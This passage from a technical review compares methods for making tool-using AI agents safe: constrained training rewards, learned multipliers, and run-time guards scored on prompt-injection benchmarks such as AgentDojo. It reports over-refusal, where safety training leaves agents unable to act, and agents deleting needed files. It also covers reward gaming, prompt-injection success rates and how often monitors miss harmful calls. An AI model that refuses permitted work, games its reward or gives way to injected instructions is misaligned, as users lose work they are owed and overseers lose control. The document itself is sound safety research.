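Loye and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing rewards like those of Sha and colleagues push agents toward refusal, because such rewards don't show which part of an attempt went wrong. *RUBAS* grades each attempt on four dimensions: whether the agent chose safe tools, gave them safe arguments, wrote a safe final response and helped the user. Each dimension has its own list of yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent called a required tool. GPT-5.1 writes the tasks and the lists. Ordinary programs check every item except refusals, which a model judge assesses.

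If p is the weighted share of items that an attempt satisfies, its score on that dimension is 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The weights are fixed for each type of task. An unfinished attempt gets −0.5. An attempt whose final response contains no reasoning loses 0.6, because a model might otherwise omit its reasoning to satisfy the safety items more easily.

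Averaging lets good scores make up for bad ones. With equal weights, an attempt that is perfectly safe but useless scores 1, 1, 1 and −1, for an average of 0.5. An attempt that fails every item on tool choice but is otherwise perfect also averages 0.5. Loye and colleagues partly guard against this by marking some items as non-negotiable. Violating one gives the whole dimension a penalty score, though the other dimensions still count toward the average.

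The first column of results averages the failure rates on four safety benchmarks, and the second shows one of the four separately.

| Model | Average risk | Successful direct injections | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 15.9% | 91.3% → 47.3% | 83.7% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% → 24.8% | 99.0% → 78.0% | 85.3% → 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% → 28.2% | 69.5% → 69.8% | 68.4% → 71.0% |

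These improvements are large, and function-calling performance, which has to serve as a proxy for over-refusal, fell only slightly. In one example, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files. With most of the other methods, the agent deleted files, while the agent trained on checklists asked for confirmation. However, direct injections remained a serious weakness, succeeding in 47% to 78% of cases.

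Loye and colleagues also trained the models with a simpler reward adapted from Sha and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk with this reward was 24.2%, clearly worse than the 15.9% with the checklist. On Qwen3-14B the difference was small, at 26.4% compared with 24.8%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the simpler reward gave a lower risk than the checklist, 24.6% compared with 28.2%, but the model had stopped making usable tool calls and scored 0.0% on function calling. Another method reduced the same model's risk to 6.9%, also with a function-calling score of 0.0%. Because an agent that can't act does little harm, a low risk score is weak evidence of safe behavior unless it is reported with a measure of success.

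Removing only the scores for tool arguments raised Qwen3-8B's safety score from 84.1% to 90.3% but lowered its function-calling score by 3.8 points. Removing only the scores for the final response lowered safety by 12 points. The trade-off therefore depends on how the scores are weighted, and a developer who wants a particular level of safety would have to search for weights that produce it. Ray and colleagues raised the same difficulty about fixed penalties for robots.

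A developer could also use a checklist to set constraints. The tool-choice and argument scores are separate until the weighted average combines them, so a developer could place a separate constraint on each score, for example with Constrained GRPO.

### Multiplying success by safety

Kang and colleagues start with an ordinary computer task and add a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake login page, without changing the user's goal. The agent can still finish safely if it avoids the hazard. They define the reward as a product:

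r = r_c × r_s

Here r_c is the degree of task completion, from 0 to 1, and r_s is 1 only if the agent never triggers the hazard. A detector checks after every step, so an agent can't trigger the hazard, tidy up and still earn the reward.

With a product, unlike a weighted sum, success can't compensate for a violation in the same attempt, but successes in other attempts still can. In the storage example, the careful policy finishes 60% of its tasks without any losses, while the reckless one finishes 90% and destroys needed data in 10%. If every loss occurs in a task that otherwise counts as finished, the reckless policy earns the reward in 80% of tasks and the careful policy in 60%. Training would still favor the reckless policy, as it did when each loss subtracted one point. A 2% limit on such losses would rule that policy out no matter how many tasks it finished. The product also gives zero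 both to an agent that stops harmlessly and to one that destroys the accounts.

Kang and colleagues didn't use the safety half of this reward in reinforcement learning. They trained the model on tasks with no added hazards and rewarded only completion. Safety came from an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 of finishing a task despite a hazard, and 81 refusals.

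| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 9 billion parameters | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard demonstrations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Extra refusals instead of hazard demonstrations | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Just 81 refusals, about 3% of the examples, raised the share of attacks avoided from 13.0% to 66.3%. The benchmark counts an attack as avoided whether the agent worked around it, refused or failed, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent completed the task safely. Replacing the hazard demonstrations with extra refusals cut task completion by 6.5 points without making the agent noticeably safer. This suggests over-refusal, although Kang and colleagues don't report a separate rate for it.

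### Whether safety survives later training

Developers often train a model for safety and then train it further to be more useful. The later stage could undo the safety gains, because it rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize harm. For Kang and colleagues' agent, safety training raised attack avoidance by 61.3 points, and later reinforcement learning for task success lowered it by 2.0 points, leaving 97% of the gain. *Safety Training May Persist* (2026) found that 84% of safety gains remained after later helpfulness training.

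This is encouraging for developers who can't repeat safety training after every change, but much less so if they have to meet a limit on violations. Suppose safety training reduces an agent's violation rate from 10% to 1%, a gain of 9 points. If 84% of that gain survives a later stage of training, the rate rises to about 2.4%, and an agent that had just met a 1% limit no longer does. With a constraint, the developer could keep the cost function and its multiplier active during the later stage, so that training would respond when violations started to rise.

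### Limits on vouchers

Gao and colleagues, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, provide the clearest example of training a language agent with a multiplier. Their agent handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food orders, and may offer the customer a voucher in at most 30% of dialogues. The reward for each turn is the customer's final satisfaction plus a score for the turn's quality, minus the multiplier λ if the agent offers a voucher.

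The multiplier follows the PID rule from the robot experiments. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats training as a control system in which the multiplier is the input and the cost limit is the target. As the agent learns to earn more reward, the pressure toward higher costs changes, so the right multiplier changes too.

Gao and colleagues compared four ways of handling the cost of vouchers in an agent with 7 billion parameters. Without a penalty, the agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of dialogues, and satisfaction averaged 2.60 on a scale of 1 to 5. A fixed penalty reduced vouchers to 24.6%, fewer than the company allowed, and lowered satisfaction to 2.52. PID control brought vouchers to 30.8%, which used the whole allowance, and produced the highest satisfaction, 2.74. A simpler adaptive update settled at 34.5%.

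This supports the case for constraints, but 30.8% is still slightly above the limit. With an easier mix of customers, the same agent gave vouchers in 34.6% of dialogues. A larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, stayed within the limit in both settings, at 27.5% and 28.7%. The comparison included only one fixed penalty, and a better-chosen one might have done as well as PID control. Gao and colleagues also normalize the reward and penalty together, which distorted the multipliers in Girgis and colleagues' experiments. This may have made the limit harder to meet.

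Vouchers are an unusually convenient cost because a program can count them without error from the agent's output. Unlike data losses, they are also common. At the 30% limit, a batch of 128 dialogues contains about 38 vouchers, which is enough to show whether the agent is near the limit.

### Limits on tokens and tool calls

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, compared learned multipliers with a range of fixed penalties. They trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to complete requests in simulated apps, and on a simple text-based gridworld. The agent had a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and received a message at every turn showing how much was left.

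Even when told they had a budget of 36 steps, the two untrained models completed only 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks within it. Training with budget-based rewards generally helped, partly because the agents learned to work in fewer steps. With a tight budget of 10 steps, some of these agents made almost two tool calls per step, while an agent trained only for task success made about one. The agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training.

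Each budget has its own chance constraint, which limits the probability of overspending, and its own learned multiplier. With a single constraint across all budgets, an agent could regularly exceed small budgets and make up for it by staying within large ones. Separate constraints could also help when harm is unevenly distributed. A developer could set one limit for live databases and another for test databases, so that care with test databases wouldn't offset losses in live ones.

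The table shows how far five of the rewards fell short of the best one at each budget, measured by the share of tasks completed within budget and averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Learned multiplier plus a penalty for the amount overspent | 2.9 points |
| No reward if the agent overspends | 3.3 points |
| Reward of −1 if the agent overspends | 6.0 points |
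| Learned multiplier alone | 7.5 points |
| Training attempts stop at the budget | 7.6 points |

The multiplier worked well when combined with a penalty for the amount over budget, but by itself it did much worse than withholding the reward. The top two rewards performed too similarly to rank, especially since most comparisons used a single training run. Where staying within budget mattered more than finishing tasks, the fixed reward of −1 generally did best. These results provide little evidence that an adaptive multiplier always beats a simple rule.

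One reason may be that Lamb and colleagues capped the multiplier at 1, the value of a finished task, so an agent that finished over budget could never score lower than one that failed within budget. The cap is reasonable for limiting tokens but would be a poor choice for limiting harm, because an agent that finished its task by destroying the accounts would score at least as well as one that stopped safely. With the cap, training also can't guarantee that the agent will stay within the permitted rate of overspending, and they conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use.

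Their agents also had information that a storage agent lacks, because software can count tokens and report the remaining budget exactly.

### Small networks and web agents

Si and colleagues come closest to the full method, with a limit, a multiplier and separate critics for fees and for the constraint. But their policy is a small network with three layers of 64 units. It chooses between a cheap language model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round of work, for up to four rounds. Neither language model changes during training. The policy can keep more than one answer, and the constraint requires that, for at least 80% or 90% of questions, the kept answers include the correct one if any sequence of choices would have produced it. Fees were up to 30% lower than with other cost-saving methods. This shows that a constraint critic can work when the policy has three choices, a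 much simpler setting than a model that writes its own database commands.

Ma and colleagues' web agent isn't a language model either. Its policy network takes in a list of numbers describing the page, recent actions and the state of the tools, then chooses one of 30 to 200 possible actions. Constraints limit requests, delay and failures such as rejected forms, and a CVaR term penalizes the worst failures. With the constraints and penalty combined, task completion rose from 72.3% to 80.5% and the failure rate fell from 18.2% to 12.5%.

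Those figures are weak evidence for the constraints. The penalty for a failure also differs between the rows the paper compares, so the improvement can't be credited to CVaR or to the limits alone. The paper gives a limit of 12 requests in one place and 35 in another. Its final training formula adds cost to reward, which would be wrong whether training maximized or minimized the total.

Dubois and colleagues describe an experiment much closer to the storage problem. Failures include confirming a payment, deleting an account and submitting the wrong final form. Separate multipliers enforce limits on calls, delay and fees, and training also minimizes the average loss in the worst 10% of attempts, but harm has no stated limit. The paper describes 1,560 tasks and says that severe failures became less frequent, but it names no model and gives no success, cost or failure rates. Its summary recommends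 an evaluation and calls the reduction in failures a target. The paper is useful as a study design but provides no measurable evidence that the design works.

### Why exploration needs a sandbox

Reinforcement learning discourages a harmful action only after the agent has tried it or something like it. Loye and colleagues trained on 2,000 harmful tasks, with eight attempts per task in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 48,000 attempts. Running those attempts on customers' accounts would be irresponsible.

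GRPO adds a practical reason to train in a sandbox, because it compares several attempts that begin from the same state. If an agent made eight attempts in one real account, the first reckless attempt would delete the needed volume, and the agent would not face the same decision in later attempts. In a sandbox, each attempt can start from a fresh copy of the account. Kang and colleagues collected their attempts from 64 environments running at once.

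Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that agents also benefit from seeing what happens after a mistake. The shortfall was 7.6 points when each training attempt stopped at the budget, and 3.3 points when the agent could exceed the budget but got no reward if it did. With the cutoff, every attempt complied automatically, so compliance in training wasn't evidence that the agent had learned to stop. Similarly, an agent that trains behind a run-time check might have a perfect record only because the check caught every dangerous call.

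### What an agent can learn wrongly

An agent trained in a sandbox learns how that sandbox responds. In Sha and colleagues' sandbox, the user approves or rejects requests at random. The agent can learn to obey the answer, but it has no incentive to explain the danger, since clear and vague requests are equally likely to be approved. A real user might approve a vague request to delete a volume without realizing that it holds last year's accounts.

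Simulated customers create a similar risk. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a language model played the customer and supplied the satisfaction score, so the agent may have learned what that model scores highly. Developers can use a language model to simulate the tools too, as in the ToolEmu system, but the agent will then learn from whatever consequences the model generates.

Training with a program that checks the result can also make an agent careless. Kang and colleagues test their checkers thoroughly. Each must score the starting state 0, a correct result 1 and several realistic mistakes below 1. One example asks the agent to put a formula in a single spreadsheet cell. To confirm that the checker tests only what the user requested, they changed two unrelated cells, and the score was supposed to remain at 1. An agent that damaged those cells while completing the task would therefore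 earn the full reward. Similarly, a storage agent could earn the full reward while deleting volumes that somebody still needs. A safer checker would compare the whole account before and after each attempt and count every needed volume that had disappeared as a cost.

The mix of tasks also matters. In Loye and colleagues' training set, 85% of the tasks were harmful and only 5% were benign, whereas most real requests are presumably legitimate. Agents could learn from such a mix to expect danger everywhere, although the modest loss in function calling suggests that this effect was limited. Planted hazards could instead lead agents to miss real dangers. Kang and colleagues draw some of theirs on top of the screenshot, and an agent might learn to recognize the drawing rather than the danger.

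Training on short tasks can miss delayed harm completely. Loye and colleagues limit each conversation to four turns. If an agent marks a volume for automatic cleanup in its second turn and the system deletes the volume a week later, the sandbox will have closed by then, and training will treat the attempt as safe.

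## Evidence from critics that check actions before they run

An agent that learned unsafe behavior in its sandbox will repeat it in real accounts, but a run-time check gives the developer another chance to prevent the harm. Fixed permissions and spending caps apply rules written in advance. The five systems in this section instead estimate how dangerous a tool call is or what it could lead to. None of them changes the agent's model, so they test whether such an estimate is useful even when it wasn't used to train the agent.

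### Estimating the closest approach to failure

A cost critic predicts the total future harm if the agent keeps its current policy. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead train a critic to predict how close the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failing. Their system, ReGuard, takes this idea from control theory.

It starts from a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure. A negative margin means that the agent has failed. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a state is

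V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

The minimum gives the worst moment of a trajectory, and the maximum gives the policy whose worst moment is least bad. The agent can stay safe if V is zero or more, but will fail whatever it does if V is negative. V is based on the best possible behavior from here on, not on how a particular agent behaves, so the same critic can be used for several agents.

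In one test, a shopping agent must bring a cart of up to 10 items within a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. To see how the critic works, suppose a smaller cart holds items costing $30, $24, $18, $12 and $6, a total of $90, and the agent can remove two. If the minimum over time were applied literally, this cart would fail from the start because it is already over budget. The example therefore uses only the total at checkout, which is also how the test measures success.

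| First removal | Total afterward | Best second removal | Total at checkout | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $60 | $24 | $36 | +14 |
| $24 | $66 | $30 | $36 | +14 |
| $18 | $72 | $30 | $42 | +8 |
| $12 | $78 | $30 | $48 | +2 |
| $6 | $84 | $30 | $54 | −4 |

Every first removal leaves the cart over budget, so a check of only whether the next cart is within budget would give the same result for all five. The safety value shows that removing the $6 item makes failure certain. ReGuard's monitor accepts an action if its value is above zero and otherwise substitutes a fallback, the action with the highest value. Here it would accept the other four removals, but instead of removing the $6 item it would remove the $30 or $24 item.

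The monitor interferes as little as it can. It allows the removal of the $12 item, even though that leaves only one safe second step. The fallback, however, ignores the user's preferences. It would leave a $36 cart without the two most expensive items, although removing the $24 and $18 items would have met the budget and kept the $30 one.

### Learning the safety value

The critic has to learn Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a after the text z. Ignoring chance, the exact rule is

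Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)}

where s′ is the next state, z′ is the text that describes it, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The closest approach to failure is either the next margin or something later, whichever is lower. Repeated updates with this rule don't necessarily settle on one answer, so Pandya and colleagues use a discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)}

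Each update now shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, which they set to 0.99.

Discounting can also cause errors here. Suppose an action keeps the margin at 10 for the next 20 steps, after which the agent unavoidably fails with a margin of −1. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is 10 − 11 × 0.99²⁰, or about +1, so the monitor would accept an action that guarantees failure. The discounted value turns negative only when nine or fewer of the good steps remain. This error could matter much more in a long software task than in a five-step shopping task.

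The critic is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. It reads a description of the situation, and its score for each possible next token serves as Q for the corresponding action. Training on the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card.

### How well ReGuard worked

In the driving test, the text gave the positions of a simulated car, two obstacles and the road edges, and the choices were to steer left, steer right or go straight. The critic alone chose each action, using a variant of the value that also counts reaching the goal. It arrived safely in 77.3% of attempts. A controller trained in the same way on the true state instead of text arrived safely in 85.2%, so working from text lowered the rate by about eight points. GPT-5, prompted to do the same task with minimal reasoning, arrived safely in 39.5%.

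The critic was less dependable as a monitor. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback could still keep the car safe, but it flagged only 56% of the actions that led to a failure the fallback couldn't prevent. Pandya and colleagues explain that the critic overestimates its fallback's ability to prevent failures.

The shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded on seven (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded on five, so the measured gain from 150 hours of training was two carts.

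A third experiment used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove. Pandya and colleagues also tested a rival monitor that had learned only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. They paired it with a strong recovery policy, which reached the goal in 81.9% of attempts when it drove alone. The combination still barely improved the rate of safe arrivals, because the monitor raised the alarm when it was too late to steer away. ReGuard, which trains its monitor and fallback together, had the highest success rate with all three models.

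ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably and a margin that shrinks gradually as danger approaches. A spending limit provides such a margin, since an agent can be $14 or $2 away from it. The storage agent has no similar margin, because a single delete command would take it from safe to failed.

### Charging each call to a shared limit

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cost limit but trains no critic. Each attempt at a task starts with 20 points, and every call uses some of them. A set of rules first estimates how many points a call should use. The rules sort the call into one of four risk levels, with base values of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12 points. They then multiply the base by 0.8 if the call only reads data or by 2.2 if it is irreversible, and they raise the estimate for outside recipients, private data and alarming tool names. A model judge,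 GPT-5 mini, also scores the call, and the final deduction combines its score with the rule-based estimate.

A tool named delete_volume would count as high risk because of the word "delete", so the rules alone would assign it 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 points. The allowance covers one such deletion but not two, even if both disks are empty. If the agent sends the same command through AWS's general tool, call_aws, the word appears only in the arguments, where the rules give it less weight. The call could then count as medium risk and get 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 points. Neither score depends on whether anyone needs the data. The judge may correct some of this from the context, but its only input is the text.

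Before a call runs, the system samples 200 versions of the agent's output for that action and scores each for risk. It then applies a spectral risk measure to that single step by taking a weighted average of roughly the riskiest 5%. If the result exceeds the remaining risk allowance, the system rejects the action, returns to the state before it and samples a different one. After about three failed retries, it gives a standard safe reply and ends the task.

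The samples show how much the model's output varies, which is useful if one version in 50 would send a file to a stranger, but not how conditions outside the model vary. Two hundred versions of the same delete command all target the same disk, and none of them shows whether it holds last year's accounts. The method also doesn't predict later calls, and it connects the steps only through the allowance that earlier calls have used up.

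Pan and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in tool replies, and on Agent-SafetyBench, which scores safe behavior across many kinds of tasks. The results for GPT-5.2 follow, along with those for two rival checks.

| Defense | Agent-SafetyBench safety score | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 6.78% | 76.91% |
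| GuardAgent | 0.675 | 1.41% | 50.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 0.808 | 4.41% | 14.59% |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.908 | 1.36% | 76.43% |

On AgentDojo, the method stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded and lowered the task completion rate by only half a percentage point. GuardAgent stopped nearly as many attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Protection was weaker on a third benchmark with more effective attacks, where direct injections still succeeded 48.4% of the time with the method, compared with 69.8% without it.

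It's harder to tell which parts of the method matter. Pan and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested direct injections against GPT-5.2 again. The attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time with one sample instead of 200, 77.8% with an ordinary average instead of the tail measure, and 81.3% without the limit. All three rates are worse than the 69.8% for an agent with no defense. Without a limit, nothing causes the system to reject an action, so it should perform about the same as no defense. With Llama 3 70B, it matched the undefended rate exactly. The gap of more than 11 points with GPT-5.2 suggests that something else differed between the tests, and the tail measure could contribute much less than these figures imply.

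Pan and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after trying seven values from 5 to 10,000, because it was a good compromise between safety and usefulness. The limit isn't a rate of harm, so a developer who wanted to lose data in at most one task in a thousand couldn't convert that goal into points. They would have to find the right limit by trial, much as with a fixed penalty in training.

They also randomly changed 10% of the scores to test the effect of errors. This raised the success rate of attacks by less than half a point, but lowered task completion by about four points. Random errors tend to cancel out over 200 samples, whereas a judge that consistently underrates deletions would make the same error in every sample. This kind of bias moved the limit in Han's experiments on single answers.

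### Forecasts, labels and probabilities

Three other systems do learn from data, but they predict different things.

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a guard that writes a short forecast of what the agent will probably do next and then judges whether it is safe. In their example, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver, and later prepares to update that driver for an unrelated job. The update looks harmless by itself but would break the earlier setup, and a guard can detect this only by connecting the two steps.

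The training data consists of 75,180 partial trajectories in which language models simulated both the agent and its tools. GPT-5.5 labeled each trajectory as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. For each one, the guard generates eight forecasts and makes eight judgments from each forecast. Half of a forecast's reward depends on how closely it resembles what happened next, and the other half depends on whether the judgments made from it are correct. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 68.0% to 35.1% when training used only the first half of the reward, and to 39.2% when it used only the second.

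The forecasts seem to help. When the finished guard had to judge actions without writing a forecast, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and task completion fell to 55.7%. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the attack success rate only to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than poor forecasting.

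*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard that works from the history and the proposed call, without making a forecast. The guard classifies whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call itself is safe. It is trained with GRPO on 2,193 labeled calls, and each wrong classification reduces the reward by a third of its maximum.

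*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method most similar to a risk critic, because it estimates a probability. The developer first lists a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The system records 30 runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows another. In one example, when the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next recorded state in 31 of 184 cases (about 17%). From these counts, the system calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

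| Study | What the check predicts | Agent | Harm, without → with the check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | The likely next events, then whether they are safe | Qwen3-32B | AgentDojo attacks, 16.6% → 5.4% | 68.0% → 68.0% |
| Mou and colleagues | Whether the current call is unsafe | GPT-4o | AgentDojo attacks, 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The probability of staying safe from now on | GPT-4o mini | Unsafe household runs, 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% |

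The rows can't be ranked because the agents and test conditions differ, but Xiong and colleagues also ran the *ToolSafe* guard on the benchmarks they used for their own guard. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the *ToolSafe* guard and 5.4% against theirs. The gap was much wider on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans with delayed consequences, at 33.2% compared with 7.5%. This is consistent with forecasting helping most with delayed harm. However, they ended the task whenever the *ToolSafe* guard reported danger, whereas its developers designed it to advise the agent and let it continue.

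The LPS-Bench results are also limited because a guard that stopped every task would have received a perfect score. Xiong and colleagues measured task completion only on AgentDojo, using 97 harmless tasks. They trained each version of the guard only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

The threshold in *ProbGuard* comes closest to the stated limit that constrained learning is supposed to enforce. If the estimates were exact and stopping were always harmless, a threshold of 0.9 would keep the violation rate at or below 10%. The agent could start only if its chance of ever doing harm was at most 10%, and stopping it early could only lower that chance. In the household tests, the violation rate was 2.6%.

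The rare-event problem returns with stricter limits. To avoid treating an unseen event as impossible, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation to every permitted transition in the household tests. If a state has 30 recorded visits and three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. A developer who wanted a limit of 0.1% would have to stop the agent in every such state that was one step from a violation, even if the agent had never committed one.

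Raising the threshold also gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. In simulated driving tests with ordinary self-driving software, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe trips, but the warning in one collision scenario came only 0.34 seconds ahead. At 0.7, the warning came 23.87 seconds ahead, but every safe trip had a false alarm. Neither the driving nor the household tests involved software tools, and it could be difficult to list the yes-or-no facts that matter for an agent with 15,000 operations.

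### Stopping, advising and recovering

The system's response to danger can matter as much as how well it detects the danger. Two of the studies compared ending the task to telling the agent about the risk and letting it try again.

| Test | No check | End the task | Warn the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2% attacks succeed, 26.9% of tasks completed | 1.0%, 20.8% | 1.2%, 42.8% |
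| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6%, 42.6% | 1.1%, 36.5% | 1.8%, 42.7% |
| Household tasks, GPT-4o mini | 40.6% of runs unsafe, 59.4% of tasks completed | 2.6%, 10.4% | 14.1%, 47.7% |

On AgentDojo, warning the agent was almost as safe as ending the task and left the agent much more useful. With GPT-4o, the agent finished more of its tasks with warnings than without any check, presumably because the warnings brought it back from the attacker's instructions to the user's. The version that ended tasks also included a separate input filter, so the two versions differed in more than how they responded to danger. On another benchmark, 26.0% of attacks succeeded when Mou and colleagues gave an agent only the guard's safety rating, compared with 7.0% when they gave it the full explanation.

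The household results are less favorable to warnings. Under a rule that ended the task, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, compared with 14.1% under warnings, because the agent could read a warning and go ahead anyway. But under the stopping rule, at least 87% of runs ended with neither an accident nor a finished task.

Stopping the task whenever the guard flags a call prevents many tasks from being completed, partly because small error rates add up over many calls. Mou and colleagues' accuracy figures for AgentDojo calls imply that their guard wrongly flagged about 64 of 868 safe calls, or 7.4%. If false alarms were independent and each one ended the task, only about 10% of tasks with 30 safe calls would reach the end. If the guard warns the agent instead, the agent may only need to try the same call again after a false alarm.

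Stopping may be unsafe as well as unhelpful. Pandya and colleagues point out that a car heading for an obstacle will crash if its controller refuses to act. In their driving tests, a monitor that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger had the lowest failure rate. They regard this as cheating, because a real car would have kept moving.

Stopping a software agent can be harmless or harmful, depending on what is stopped. Blocking one delete command does no damage, but ending the whole task can leave an order paid for and never shipped. The check that ended the task would still record a success.

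Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 language models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Across 144 simulated tasks, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent with the full instruction stopped and asked which one he meant, while agents without it guessed.

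The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. GPT-5 gained 0.33 points while quitting only 12% of the tasks, so an agent can become safer without abandoning most of its work.

The scoring can't show whether quitting is safe, though, because the judge rated only the risk of the calls that the agent had executed. An agent that made one harmless change and then quit would receive full marks for safety, even if leaving the job half done caused damage. The tasks also centered on vague instructions, for which stopping to ask is often the right response. The results are good evidence for quitting before the first risky call, but they provide little evidence about quitting partway through a series of changes.

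A fallback could also hand the decision to a person, but people don't always take advice. Pandya and colleagues had their guard advise a simulated driver, played by another language model, that listened only to urgent warnings. The advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of trips still failed, even though the researchers gave the guard the correct steering choice each time. An agent that asks permission to delete a disk faces a similar problem if its user is used to clicking "yes".

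Of these systems, only ReGuard learns a recovery action from its consequences. A software equivalent would have to learn when to finish a half-completed change, when to reverse it and when to leave everything alone. It would need a sandbox that shows the results of each choice.

### A separate check or a safer agent

The main practical argument for a separate check is that it works with an agent nobody can retrain. ReGuard protected three models without access to their weights, and Pan and colleagues applied their method to GPT-5.2, whose weights are not public. A company can also tighten a check in an afternoon, whereas adding a limit through constrained training requires retraining and retesting the agent.

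Training has an advantage over checks because the agent learns to choose a better plan from the start. A check can stop the agent from deleting a disk, but it can't make the agent look for backups first unless it also gives advice that the agent follows. Checks also slow down every task. Pan and colleagues' sampling method used 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defense.

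The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Like a cost critic, the transition counts in *ProbGuard* become outdated when training changes the agent. A guard trained on one agent's mistakes may also be worse at catching those of the agent's successor. Mou and colleagues list training the guard and agent separately as a limitation of their work and suggest training them together. That would be close to constrained reinforcement learning with a shared critic, which none of the five systems attempts.

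Combining training with a check still looks like the better choice for dangerous tools, but multiplying their failure rates exaggerates the benefit. Suppose training reduces the share of tasks with a harmful call from 10% to 2%, and a check misses 44% of harmful calls, the rate at which ReGuard missed doomed steering choices. If the misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, harm occurs in 0.88% of tasks. Reaching 0.1% would require a check that misses no more than one harmful call in 20.

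The check's misses probably aren't independent of the agent's mistakes. Training removes the mistakes that the agent can recognize from the text, so the text likely gives little warning of those that remain. A check that reads the same text will tend to miss them too. If it misses 90% of the remaining harmful calls, the rate of harm falls only from 2% to 1.8%.

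## How well text reveals what an action will do

A critic that reads the same text as the agent lacks the same information. Suppose two companies each have an idle 100-gibibyte disk, and the two disks look identical in every reply from AWS. Nobody at the first company has used its disk since 2020, but the finance team at the second attaches its disk for a few hours each quarter to update the accounts. The same delete command would remove unneeded data at the first company but destroy the accounts at the second.

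The text may not contain the decisive fact, or the model may fail to act on that fact even when the text includes it. Better training can help with the second problem, but the first requires more information or a safer action.

### When identical text calls for different actions

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a precise condition for the first problem. Let h and h′ be two histories of what really happened, let Γ(h) be the text the agent sees after h, and let A(h) be the set of next actions that are safe and correct after h. The agent faces an ambiguity it can't resolve if

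Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

Because the text is the same in both cases and no action is right in both, an agent that has only this text can't guarantee the right choice, however well it reasons. Wang gives the example of an agent that requests a change but gets no reply because the connection times out, so it doesn't know whether the change went through. Repeating the request could duplicate the change, but not repeating it could leave the task unfinished.

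The two disks meet this condition if the agent can only delete or keep them. Wang describes two solutions. A tool can expose the missing fact, for example by listing everyone who attached the disk in the past year, or it can offer an action that is acceptable in both cases, such as saving a copy before deletion. Asking the user is also safe in both cases, but it settles the question only if the user knows about the finance team.

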